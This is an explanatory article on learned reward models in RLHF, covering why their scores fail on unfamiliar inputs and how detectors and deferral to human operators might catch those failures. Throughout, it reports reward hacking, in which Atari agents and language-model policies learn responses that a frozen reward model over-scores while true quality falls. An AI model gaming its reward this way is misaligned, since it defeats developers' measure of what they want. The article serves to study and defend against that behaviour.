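# Out-of-distribution detection and deferral to humans as safeguards for learned reward models

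## Reward models and why they fail away from their training data

A reward model is a neural network trained on human judgments to score behavior or text. Developers use reward models when they cannot write down a rule for what they want. For example, nobody has a formula for a good summary, but most people can say which of two summaries they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with ChatGPT, uses many such choices to train a reward model, then trains a second system, the policy, to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. RLHF is now one of several training stages, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers, and for mathematics and code they add reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. Reward models cover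 qualities such as tone and helpfulness, which no program can check.

A reward model's scores become unreliable on inputs unlike its training data, but they look the same as reliable ones. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) named two ways to cope until there is a principled solution: detect the unfamiliar input and defer to a human operator, or widen the training data to cover the relevant cases.

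### Training on comparisons

Reward models are trained on comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses and a label for the response that a person preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from a public dataset. A user asked who the South African president is. One language model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The user preferred the second answer.

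The standard method assumes that every response has a hidden quality and that people's choices are noisy readings of it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B for prompt x depends only on the difference between their scores r:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

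The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and a large positive difference gives a value close to 1. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing this loss, averaged over all comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

Suppose the network gives the Ramaphosa answer 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the network predicts that 82 people in 100 would choose Ramaphosa. The user did choose Ramaphosa, so the loss is 0.20. If the user had chosen Zuma, the loss would have been 1.70, and the correction to the scores would have been about four and a half times as strong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this procedure is logistic regression on score differences. Developers usually build the network by taking an existing language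 model and adding a small layer that reads the model's internal state at the last word of the response and outputs one number. According to Lambert, they commonly train for only one pass over the data to avoid overfitting.

Because only differences enter the loss, training does not fix the level of the scores. Add to every score a quantity C(x) that depends on the prompt and not on the response:

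(r(x, A) + C(x)) − (r(x, B) + C(x)) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

The added term cancels. With C(x) = 100, the two answers above score 102.0 and 100.5, but the predicted probability is still 0.82 and the loss is still 0.20. Two reward models can therefore fit the same data equally well but differ in the level of their scores on every prompt.

This does not harm a policy trained on the scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) includes a proof that adding any term of this kind leaves the best policy under the usual RLHF objective unchanged. But the term matters to anyone using the score as a warning sign, because a score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another does not establish that the first response is better or more familiar. It also matters for an ensemble, meaning several reward models trained separately, whose disagreement engineers read as uncertainty. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023)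 point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the median or minimum of several scores is meaningless if each model has learned its own C(x). They add a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, instead use a network that reads both responses together and outputs only the difference. Without some such step, a wide spread of scores may reflect real uncertainty or only that the networks reached different but equivalent solutions.

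### Where developers use the score

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. The usual objective also subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, normally the model as it stood before this stage. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It slows the policy's departure from its starting point but, as Eisenstein and colleagues note, does not address errors in the reward model itself. The comparisons used to train the reward model also often come from responses by a model other than the reference policy.

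In best-of-N selection, the policy generates N responses to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This method does not change the policy or require further training, and it works with almost any model. The selected response can still differ a good deal from a typical one, especially when N is large.

The score also has uses while a system is running. An agent that plans by simulating the consequences of its actions can use the reward model to score the simulated outcomes and discard a bad plan before acting on it. Related models score individual reasoning steps so that a search can drop weak branches early. Operators can also monitor a deployed model by scoring its responses as it produces them. An unfamiliar input during planning or monitoring needs an immediate decision, whereas a doubtful response during training can often wait for a label.

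### How unfamiliar inputs arise

A reward model's training distribution describes which inputs it learned from and how often they occurred, and the distribution's support is the set of inputs that could occur in it. Distribution shift means that later inputs come from a different distribution. The shift may change only how often inputs occur. If one training comparison in ten thousand concerned tax law, a tax adviser's customers will send the model mostly inputs that are inside the support but similar to very few of its training examples. Other inputs are outside the support, such as Spanish text for a model whose comparisons were all in English.

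The most obvious cause is new prompts, as when users ask about subjects, or in languages, that the people who collected the data did not foresee. Responses can also take an unfamiliar form even when the question is familiar. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) gives the example of a reward model trained on one language model's responses and used to score another's. It reports that Llama models tend to write a few structured reasoning steps, while Qwen models write longer responses.

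In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) used translation to separate the effects of unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses. They tested an open reward model on English texts with pairs of summaries, translating the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German. With everything in English, the model picked the preferred summary 72.3% of the time. Accuracy fell to 70.3% with translated prompts, 65.7% with translated responses and 64.4% with both translated. Random guessing would score 50%. Translation is a mild change, because the underlying network had been trained on many languages before it was trained to score, but translating the responses clearly lowered accuracy more than translating the prompts.

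Optimization against the reward model is the remaining cause, and the worst. On a new prompt, the reward model may score responses too high or too low, and some of these errors do no damage. Selecting for high scores favors the responses that were scored too high. For example, a reward model might score 99% of a policy's responses correctly and give the other 1% far higher scores than they deserve. The model would look excellent on a random sample, but best-of-N would return an over-scored response whenever the N candidates included one, which happens 15% of the time for N = 16, 47% for N = 64 and 92% for N = 256. Reinforcement learning goes further by changing the policy until such responses are no longer rare.

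Liu and colleagues argue that a low average error over the original comparisons does not limit the error at the response that optimization selects, which is the error that matters. As the policy changes, it produces responses that were rare or absent in the training data, so the reward model must score responses from a distribution that its own scores helped to create. High accuracy on held-out comparisons does not ensure accuracy on these responses. The result is usually called reward hacking, in which a response gets a high score without having the quality the reward model was meant to measure.

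Network design also contributes to these failures. Leike and colleagues observe that common networks consist of piecewise linear functions, which continue in a straight line far from the training data. The estimated reward therefore goes toward positive or negative infinity for extreme inputs, and training moves the policy toward inputs where the estimate is high.

### The frozen reward model in Atari

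Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, showed this happening in an experiment where they could check the reward model against the true game score. They trained agents on nine Atari games without giving them access to the score. Each agent first imitated recordings of an expert player. An annotator then compared pairs of clips of the agent's play, each about 1.7 seconds long, and a reward model learned from these choices by the Bradley-Terry method, with the rewards summed over each clip. The fullest schedule used 6,800 labels over 50 million steps of play. In most runs the annotator was a program that preferred the clip with the higher game score, which removed human error. The researchers also blacked out the on-screen score so that the network could not read it.

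During this training the reward model and the agent developed together, with new labels arriving on the agent's latest behavior. Afterward the researchers froze the reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent was not significantly better than the original in any game, even though it had a finished reward model from its first step. It was much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those games the predicted reward rose during training while the game score collapsed, because the agent had learned behaviors that the reward model scored too highly. The published curves show one run for each of these three games, which is enough to establish that the failure occurs but not how often.

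Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the feedback, even though the reward models came from successful runs and had fitted their comparisons well. In the original runs, an exploit received corrective labels once it became common in the agent's play. The frozen runs had no such labels, so out-of-distribution detection would have had to catch the exploits.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, repeated the freeze-and-retrain procedure in settings simple enough to trace the cause. In one, a small doorway connects two rooms, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. The agent that gathered the comparisons seldom went into the outer room, so the data hardly constrained the learned rewards there, and single networks sometimes made them spuriously high. Some new agents trained on a single frozen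 network ended up with almost no true reward. Averaging five networks lowered these spurious rewards, and every new agent trained on the average did at least as well as the agent that gathered the comparisons.

In their other experiment, with a simulated running robot, more practice between rounds of labeling improved the original agent, but agents trained later on the frozen reward did worse. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the extra practice filled the dataset with good running and left few comparisons involving bad running, where a beginner needs guidance. A reward model can thus become less reliable for a new policy as the old policy improves. Both settings used simple true rewards and synthetic preferences, so the explanation may not carry over unchanged to the Atari games or to language models.

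Language models show the same symptoms. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each of several tasks, starting from five networks that differed only in the random seed of their initial training. On familiar data, the 25 were nearly equal in accuracy. At the largest of the three sizes, accuracy on one summarization task averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two reward models from different initial trainings disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best, and their rankings grew further apart as reinforcement learning changed the policy. The comparisons used to train the reward models determined how they behaved on familiar responses, but much of their behavior on other responses was left to chance.

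*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a pattern similar to the Atari curves with a different type of reward, in which a grader checks each response against a list of criteria. On medical questions outside the training set, the true score and its proxy rose together at first. The true score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the proxy kept rising to 72%.

Collapse is not inevitable. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a language model as judge and took as the reward its stated probability that an answer was correct, adjusted to match the actual frequency of correct answers. It made this adjustment once, on answers from four other language models, and then froze the reward. Over 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy of the new policy's answers, and no reward hacking appeared. This is good evidence that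 a frozen reward can remain reliable when the policy changes, but the policy was small, the questions had an answer key, and the run was short. Steps in different experiments are not strictly comparable, but a 100-step run in *Rubric Dropout* would have ended well before the true score began to fall.

### The two stopgaps

Leike and colleagues wanted a reward model to be accurate in situations the agent has never visited, so that it would encourage the agent to explore courses of action that would turn out well and discourage it from trying harmful ones. They considered distribution shift a more severe problem for the reward model than for the policy, because developers can sometimes repair a damaged policy with further training if the reward model is intact. They knew of no principled solution, and suggested that in the meantime developers could detect out-of-distribution inputs and defer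 to humans, or widen the training distribution.

Both stopgaps depend on conditions that are hard to meet. Widening the training data works fully only if the new data cover "all relevant cases", and it is hard to list in advance the responses that optimization will find. Deferring to humans requires an unfamiliarity score that is high where the reward model is wrong. It also requires an operator who can judge the case better than the model can, and Leike and colleagues themselves expected many tasks to be too complex for an unaided person to evaluate.

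They returned to deferral when they discussed uncertainty estimates. If a reward model estimated its uncertainty well, developers could ask people for labels where they would be most informative, and the agent could defer to a human or act cautiously when an input did not resemble the training data. They named ensembles as a very strong baseline for such estimates. They also warned that handling out-of-distribution states reliably would need better estimates than deep learning could supply in 2018, so the proposal depended on a component that was not yet available. Whether later detectors are good enough has to be measured.

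### Two kinds of uncertainty and two measures of a detector

Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little data and shrinks as more is collected, while aleatoric uncertainty remains however much data one collects. If half of all readers prefer a blunt answer to some question and half prefer a gentle one, a well-trained reward model gives the two answers equal scores and a preference probability of 0.5, and another thousand labels would not change that. On a prompt in a language absent from its training data, the same model may return 0.95 while a copy trained from a different random start returns 0.2, a disagreement that more comparisons in that language would resolve.

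The predicted probability therefore can't establish whether a comparison is unfamiliar, because it can be near 0.5 for a familiar comparison and near 1 for an unfamiliar one. Xu and colleagues send doubtful comparisons to a stronger language model, selecting them only by epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the reward model's lack of knowledge. They reason that a better judge can correct for that lack of knowledge but can add little where people disagree.

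A detector gives each input an unfamiliarity score and flags inputs that score above a threshold. Researchers test it on a set of familiar inputs and a set of unfamiliar ones, and they usually report two figures. One is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and chance gives 0.5. For example, if three unfamiliar inputs score 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 and four familiar ones score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the unfamiliar input scores higher in 11 of the 12 possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.92.

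FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95%, is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass without a flag at the single threshold that lets 95% of familiar inputs pass. By convention, "familiar" is the positive verdict, so a false positive is an unfamiliar input that the detector misses. Lower is better, and a detector that guesses at random scores 95%.

AUROC and FPR@95 can give quite different impressions of the same detector. A detector might rank 80% of unfamiliar inputs above every familiar one but be unable to distinguish the other 20% from familiar inputs. Its AUROC is 0.90, which sounds strong, but its FPR@95 is 19%, so nearly one unfamiliar input in five reaches the reward model unflagged. Both metrics are also calculated on a fixed sample of unfamiliar inputs. If flagged responses earn no reward and the reward model over-scores some of the unfamiliar responses that go unflagged, training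 will shift the policy toward those responses, and the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector misses in use will rise above 19%.

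## Measuring how reward errors grow on unfamiliar inputs

AUROC and FPR@95 measure how well a detector separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, not how accurate the reward model is. A reward model can be right about an input unlike anything in its training data, so before building a detector, an engineer needs to know whether the model makes more errors on unfamiliar inputs, and how many more.

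Suppose a detector works perfectly and flags exactly the unfamiliar inputs. There are four cases:

| | Reward model prefers the better response | Reward model prefers the worse response |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | No flag and no harm | No flag, and the error goes through |
| Unfamiliar input | A flag that wastes the operator's time | A flag that lets the operator correct the error |

Even a perfect detector helps only when the reward model is wrong about an unfamiliar input. Many errors on familiar inputs come from the labelers. If the people who compared responses tended to favor long ones, the reward model learns to do the same and scores padded answers too highly, even though such answers are familiar. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives length as an example of such a shortcut, and warns that high accuracy on held-out comparisons can hide systematic failure on some prompts or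 for a minority of raters. The held-out labels come from the same people as the training labels, so they repeat the same biases.

These errors are probably common. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 recent reward models on prompts that described a situation in which only one of four responses was appropriate. The best model chose that response 49.27% of the time. The paper did not test an out-of-distribution detector, but one would likely classify many of the misjudged inputs as familiar, because requests for a particular style are ordinary text.

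### Accuracy and confidence on translated and scrambled text

LeVine and colleagues made an early measurement of reward errors on unfamiliar inputs. They tested an OpenAssistant reward model on Summarize From Feedback, a collection of human choices between summaries. The reward model was built on DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model that reads text but does not generate it. In addition to the translation test, they inserted, deleted or replaced words at random with a chosen probability. At 25%, a sentence about whether a relationship could be fixed contained the words "this juryman vasty relationship can be trombidiid or not".

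Besides accuracy, they measured calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Confidence here is the predicted probability of the response that the model prefers. If a model makes 100 choices with 80% confidence, about 80 should be correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts choices into ten bands by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more choices. The results for translated text, averaged over the three languages, were:

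| Text in a foreign language | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Prompt | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| Both responses | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Prompt and responses | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating prompts improved calibration, but translating responses clearly worsened it. Accuracy with translated responses was similar across the three languages, ranging from 65.2% in German to 66.4% in Spanish.

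LeVine and colleagues varied the size of the shift by scrambling the responses to different degrees. With a little scrambling, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model was overconfident. With heavy scrambling, confidence also fell, and the model became better calibrated than on the original text, but only because its low confidence matched its poor accuracy. Inputs just outside the training data are more dangerous, because the model makes more mistakes on them but its confidence hardly changes. Translated responses, which had a higher ECE, fit that description. Optimized responses may fit it too, since they are usually readable text, but this experiment did not include any.

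Scrambled prompts lowered accuracy much less. Even completely random prompts lowered it less than the researchers expected. The model may have judged the summaries largely on their form, with little reference to the text they summarized. For a reward model like that, a detector that examines only prompts would miss most of the loss in accuracy.

### The energy score on a reward model

LeVine and colleagues also tested a detector, the energy score, which they took from work on classifiers. A classifier outputs one number per class, and that number tends to be larger when an input resembles the class's training examples. The energy score combines these numbers, and a high value suggests that the input resembles none of the classes. For a reward model, the two responses take the place of the classes:

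S = −log(e^(r(x, A)) + e^(r(x, B)))

The method needs only the two rewards, so it works without access to the network's internal states. With translated prompts, its AUROC averaged 63% and its FPR@95 was 69%. With translated responses the figures were 73% and 71%, and with both translated they were 77% and 60%. By AUROC, the score detected the more damaging shifts better. But at the standard threshold it missed at least 60% of the translated text on average, although a simple language-identification program would catch nearly all of it. The model's own confidence was an even worse detector.

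The energy score also depends on the level of the rewards, which training on comparisons does not fix. Adding a constant C to both rewards gives:

−log(e^(r(x, A) + C) + e^(r(x, B) + C)) = −log(e^C × (e^(r(x, A)) + e^(r(x, B)))) = S − C

Two responses with rewards of 2.0 and 0.5 have an energy score of −2.20. Subtracting 3 from both rewards raises the score to 0.80. The predicted preference stays at 82%, but a threshold at zero would pass the original pair and flag the shifted one. Classifier training also allows a constant to be added to every output without changing the predictions, and the energy score often works there anyway, so this problem doesn't rule out using it. But a threshold chosen for one reward model may be wrong for another that fits the comparisons equally well.

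A more serious weakness is that the energy score is roughly the larger reward with its sign reversed, because the logarithm of the sum is always between the larger reward and that reward plus 0.69. The score flags pairs in which both responses have low rewards, so it may flag two poor summaries of a familiar text. But a response that exploits the reward model has a very high reward, which makes it look more familiar than almost anything else. A detector meant to guard against reward hacking therefore needs some other source of information.

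### How many errors a perfect detector could reach

LeVine and colleagues' accuracy figures limit how much detection could improve their model's results. Suppose that of 1,000 comparisons, 900 are familiar and 100 have both prompt and responses in an unfamiliar language. The reward model would get 27.7% of the familiar ones wrong (about 249) and 35.6% of the unfamiliar ones (about 36). If a perfect detector sent every unfamiliar comparison to a human who never made mistakes, the human would correct 36 of the 285 errors, or about one in eight. Accuracy would rise from 71.5% to 75.1%.

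Only a small part of even that gain comes from detecting unfamiliar text, because the reward model was wrong so often on familiar text that almost any review would help. An operator who reviewed 100 comparisons chosen at random would find about 28 errors, and the perfect detector would add only seven or eight.

The proportions reverse if optimization makes most inputs unfamiliar. With 100 familiar comparisons and 900 unfamiliar ones, the same error rates give about 28 and 320 errors, so 92% of all errors are on comparisons the detector could flag. But the detector would flag 900 of every 1,000 comparisons, and the operator would have to judge them in place of the reward model. The calculation also assumes that responses found by optimization are no harder to score than translated ones.

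### Newer measurements across subjects and designs

Later work shows that the accuracy lost on unfamiliar inputs varies with the kind of input. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from six language models of one to eight billion parameters, using UltraFeedback, a public set of chat comparisons. The reward models averaged 75.2% accuracy on held-out chat comparisons. Accuracy fell to 66.5% on paraphrased or translated versions of the responses, and to 62.1% on mathematics and code. These drops are somewhat larger than those LeVine and colleagues found, despite the newer networks.

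Razin and colleagues then trained the same six models on mathematics alone. The models reached 97.1% accuracy on held-out problems and 98.8% on mathematics from a different benchmark, but only 50.5% on chat and code, no better than guessing. Detection would help far more here. If 100 of 1,000 inputs were chat or code, a model with these accuracies would make about 26 errors on the 900 familiar inputs and about 50 on the others, so a perfect detector could flag the inputs that cause about two-thirds of the errors.

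The same experiments included a design for which unfamiliarity was a poor guide to error. An implicit reward model has no separate scoring layer. Its reward is based on how much more probable a response has become under the trained language model than under the original one:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here π is the trained model, π_ref is the original model, and β is a fixed scale. With the same chat data, loss and starting models, this design averaged 64.6% accuracy on familiar comparisons, 60.2% on reworded ones and 72.0% on mathematics and code. A detector that sent mathematics and code to an operator would have deferred the inputs on which the reward model was most accurate.

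In a smaller experiment, Razin and colleagues trained both designs to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement, using four fixed wordings of each. Both reached perfect accuracy on those wordings. On paraphrases, the ordinary reward models remained perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. According to their analysis, ordinary reward models learn mostly through the network's internal representation of a response, which is similar for "yes" and "certainly". Implicit ones depend more on the exact words, and raising the reward of one wording can lower the reward of a synonym. An engineer therefore can't judge unfamiliarity from the data alone, because a change that has no effect on one network's accuracy can make another network trained on the same comparisons wrong almost every time.

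### Accuracy during optimization

Tests that use translation or new subjects miss the shift that matters most in training, which the policy itself causes. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this shift directly in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They trained a network to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in the reward model's training responses. They called a response unsupported if the network gave even one of its tokens a near-zero probability. They collected the responses a policy produced during reinforcement learning and paired each with the starting policy's answer to the same prompt. They treated a larger reward model's preference within each pair as correct.

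In three runs with different random seeds, the reward model chose correctly on 75.9%, 71.6% and 74.8% of supported pairs, about the same as on its ordinary test set. Its accuracy on unsupported pairs was only 58.1%, 62.3% and 59.0%. The share of unsupported responses grew as training continued. These results are the best evidence here that unfamiliarity predicts errors on the responses a policy actually produces.

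Length may explain part of the gap. One rare token is enough to make a response unsupported, so longer responses are more likely to be unsupported. If each token had a 0.1% chance of being rare, about 10% of 100-token responses would be unsupported, but 39% of 500-token responses would be. Responses in these runs grew toward the maximum length, and reward models also often over-score long responses. A fair test would compare supported and unsupported responses of equal length.

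Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found an even larger decline on a summarization task. They measured accuracy on the current policy's responses, and it dropped toward 50% as standard training moved the policy away from its starting point. Smaller reward models lost accuracy faster. Some of this decline may occur because a policy's responses often become more alike during training, which makes them harder to rank. Dai and colleagues avoided that problem by always comparing with the starting policy.

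Ono and colleagues also used a measure that more closely reflects how training uses rewards. Their algorithm generates several responses to a prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. A positive result makes the response more likely in future and a negative result makes it less likely, so a wrong sign pushes the policy in the wrong direction. Under standard training, the share of responses with the wrong sign grew over time.

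Collecting more comparisons of the original kind may not stop reward errors from growing as the policy changes. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat the reward model as a network too simple to match human judgment everywhere. With unlimited data from the starting policy, the model would fit that policy's responses as well as it could. After the policy changes, a different fit would usually be better, but training on the original data would not favor it. Suppose readers prefer longer summaries up to 100 words and shorter ones beyond that, but the model can learn only a straight line. Trained on summaries of 20 to 80 words, it learns that longer is always better, and another million comparisons in that range would reinforce the mistake. The argument is weaker for networks flexible enough to represent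 the true preference, though with limited data they can still be wrong about responses the starting policy rarely produces.

Both sets of experiments on optimized responses used another model in place of human judges, because labeling at every stage of training is expensive. Dai and colleagues added a check with GPT-4o as the judge. Their reward model was 82.9% accurate on held-out comparisons similar to its training data, but the policy still got worse during standard reinforcement learning. It beat its starting point in 50.8% of comparisons after 79 steps and in only 46.8% after 158 steps, even though its reward kept rising.

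The table shows the share of all errors that a perfect detector could catch at the measured error rates. The figures for Dai and colleagues use the average of their three runs.

| Measurement | 10% of inputs unfamiliar | 50% unfamiliar | 90% unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeVine and colleagues, translated prompts and responses | 12% | 56% | 92% |
| Razin and colleagues, chat model on mathematics and code | 15% | 60% | 93% |
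| Dai and colleagues, unsupported responses | 15% | 61% | 93% |
| Razin and colleagues, mathematics model on chat and code | 65% | 94% | 99% |

When 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, at least 85% of each chat and summarization model's errors occur on familiar inputs, where a detector can't catch them. Improving those models on familiar inputs would help more than any detector. By contrast, a detector for the mathematics model would be worth building even if unfamiliar inputs were rare.

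### Testing a particular reward model

Since results differ so much, engineers need to test their own reward model with their own policy rather than rely on a public leaderboard. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared ways of predicting which reward model would train the best policy. Accuracy on RewardBench2, a general benchmark, was a much worse predictor than accuracy on prompts from the policy's training set.

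It helps to change prompts and responses separately, as *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) does. For unfamiliar prompts, it moved from the TL;DR summarization data to news articles. For unfamiliar responses, it kept prompts from UltraFeedback and collected new labels on responses from another language model, Llama 3 8B. Neither change holds difficulty constant. News summaries, for example, may be easier or harder to compare than TL;DR summaries. Translation controls difficulty better because the same pair of responses appears in both tests with the same correct answer, provided that the translator preserves the difference in quality.

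*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback. A measure of how well the training comparisons connected to the test comparisons helped explain differences in accuracy that the size of the reward gaps did not. Engineers can calculate this measure from the data, so it could serve as a warning sign. Four datasets are too few to establish a general rule, but the result supports checking coverage before blaming the network.

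The most direct test uses responses from the policy at several stages of training, with labels that do not depend on the reward model. Labeling is easy where an answer key exists. *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, for example, recorded the true correctness of all 25,600 responses in each training run. Without an answer key, people must label a sample, and detecting small differences requires a large one. With 400 familiar and 400 unfamiliar comparisons, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 3.3 percentage points. That is small enough to detect the eight-point drop LeVine and colleagues found when both prompt and responses were in another language. Detecting the two-point drop they found when only the prompt was in another language would take about 4,000 comparisons in each group.

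*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* recommends watching three things between rounds of labeling: the distribution of scores, disagreement among different graders, and responses with unusually high reward but little independent support. These signals can help identify where to collect labels next, though scores can change without becoming less accurate.

Once labels are available, an engineer can sort the inputs by a candidate detector's score and calculate the reward model's error rate in each tenth. If the error rate is 40% in the most unfamiliar tenth and averages 25% in the rest, a reviewer will find about 40 errors per 100 cases from that tenth, compared with 26 or 27 per 100 cases chosen at random. If the error rates are equal, an operator would find just as many errors by choosing cases at random, even though the detector may have an excellent AUROC for identifying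 unfamiliar inputs.

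## Building a detector for a reward model

Engineers can use several other methods to try to catch the over-scored responses that the energy score misses. They can train several reward models and compare their outputs, measure how far the network's internal representation of an input lies from those of the training comparisons, train the network to output a spread along with each reward, or look for outliers in a compressed internal representation. Some of these methods measure something other than unfamiliarity.

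### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble can serve as a detector if its members agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones. The obvious way to measure disagreement is to run every model on the input and take the standard deviation of their scores.

This procedure can give the wrong answer when applied to raw scores. Suppose one model gives responses A and B scores of 3 and 1, and another gives them 13 and 11. Both differences are 2, so both models predict that 88% of people would choose A. On a second pair, the first model gives 3 and 1 and the other gives 2 and 4, so the models disagree about which response is better, although their scores are closer than on the first pair.

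| | Model 1 (A, B) | Model 2 (A, B) | Spread of A's scores | Spread of B's scores | Spread of differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 3, 1 | 13, 11 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 |
| Second pair | 3, 1 | 2, 4 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

A detector that used raw scores would flag the first pair and pass the second. Engineers should measure disagreement on the differences instead. With K models, where model k gives the difference d_k and the average difference is m:

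d_k = r_k(x, A) − r_k(x, B)

u = √( Σ (d_k − m)² / (K − 1) )

A single response has to be compared with something, such as the starting policy's answer to the same prompt. Best-of-N selection and many reinforcement learning algorithms already generate several responses per prompt, and subtracting the average score from each response's score has the same effect.

The alternative is to control the level of the scores during training, using the penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues added. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of detectors for reward models, includes this penalty and describes it as crucial but often overlooked. The penalty applies only to the training prompts, so on a very different prompt the models' score levels may drift apart, increasing the raw spread even if every model prefers the same response. That could help detect unfamiliar prompts, but it would exaggerate the uncertainty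 about which response is better.

Five complete reward models cost five times as much to train and to run as one. Most cheaper versions share a single language model. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) put ten scoring heads on one Gemma-2B model. Only 20,480 parameters needed training, and one pass through the network produced all ten rewards. *RewardUQ* tested three other versions:

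- Twenty small networks read the same internal state. A penalty keeps each one near its own random starting point, so that they do not all converge on the same solution.
- Eight sets of low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small trainable matrices added to the language model's layers, each produce their own internal state and reward.
- Dropout switches off a random part of the last internal state and recomputes the reward, 20 times over.

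Sharing a pretrained network saves money but makes the members of an ensemble more alike. Eisenstein and colleagues used one reward model to select the best of several responses, then scored that response with other reward models. Those built on the same pretrained network also tended to overrate it. Those built on a network pretrained from a different random seed scored it significantly lower, and the gap remained with larger models. Few engineers can afford to pretrain several language models for a detector, so most ensembles in practice share one pretrained network.

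A high disagreement score from an ensemble is fairly good evidence that the training comparisons did not determine the answer, but a low score is weaker evidence that they did. This is because judges with related data and architectures can share the errors that optimization finds, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out.

### A Gaussian-process output layer

Xu and colleagues' pairwise network outputs only a reward difference, which avoids the problem of levels. They used a spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) to estimate uncertainty from this single network. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts from nearby known examples and becomes less certain the farther an input is from them.

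The network first turns the prompt and both responses into an internal state h, a long list of numbers. Spectral normalization limits how far certain layers can stretch their inputs. Its purpose is to keep distances inside the network meaningful, so that an unfamiliar input does not end up with the same internal state as a familiar one. The output layer then converts h into D random features:

φ(h) = √(2a² / D) · cos(Wh + b)

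Here a is a fixed scale, and W and b contain random numbers that training never changes. The dot product of two inputs' features measures their similarity. It is about a² if the inputs' internal states are nearly identical and about zero if they are far apart. The network's raw output g is a weighted sum of the features, and training adjusts the weights with the usual preference loss.

After training, one more pass over the data builds a matrix that records which directions in feature space the training comparisons covered. With p_i as the predicted probability for comparison i, the matrix and the resulting uncertainty are:

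Σ⁻¹ = τI + Σ_i p_i (1 − p_i) φ_i φ_iᵀ

u = √(1 + λ φᵀ Σ φ)

The constants τ and λ are hyperparameters, and I is the identity matrix. The final reward difference is g / u, which moves the predicted probability toward 0.5 as uncertainty grows.

An example with two features shows why u is larger for inputs far from the training data. Let τ and λ equal 1, and suppose all 100 training comparisons have features (1, 0) and a predicted probability of 0.5. Each comparison adds 0.25 to the matrix's first diagonal entry, which rises from 1 to 26, while the second stays at 1. A new input with features (1, 0) has u = √(1 + 1/26), or about 1.02. An input with features (0, 1), a direction absent from the training comparisons, has u = √2, or about 1.41. If the raw output is 2 in both cases, the network predicts a probability of 88% for the familiar input and 80% for the unfamiliar one.

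The score u has a ceiling. The cosines keep the features from growing, so u cannot rise much above √(1 + λa²/τ). Beyond some distance from the training data, engineers can no longer use the score to tell strange inputs from very strange ones.

The other is that lopsided comparisons add little weight. A comparison predicted at 0.5 adds 0.25, but one predicted at 0.99 adds only 0.0099, so about 25 of the second kind lower u as much as one of the first. Even if the training data contain many easy comparisons of some type, the detector may treat that type as rather unfamiliar and send an operator cases that the reward model already gets right.

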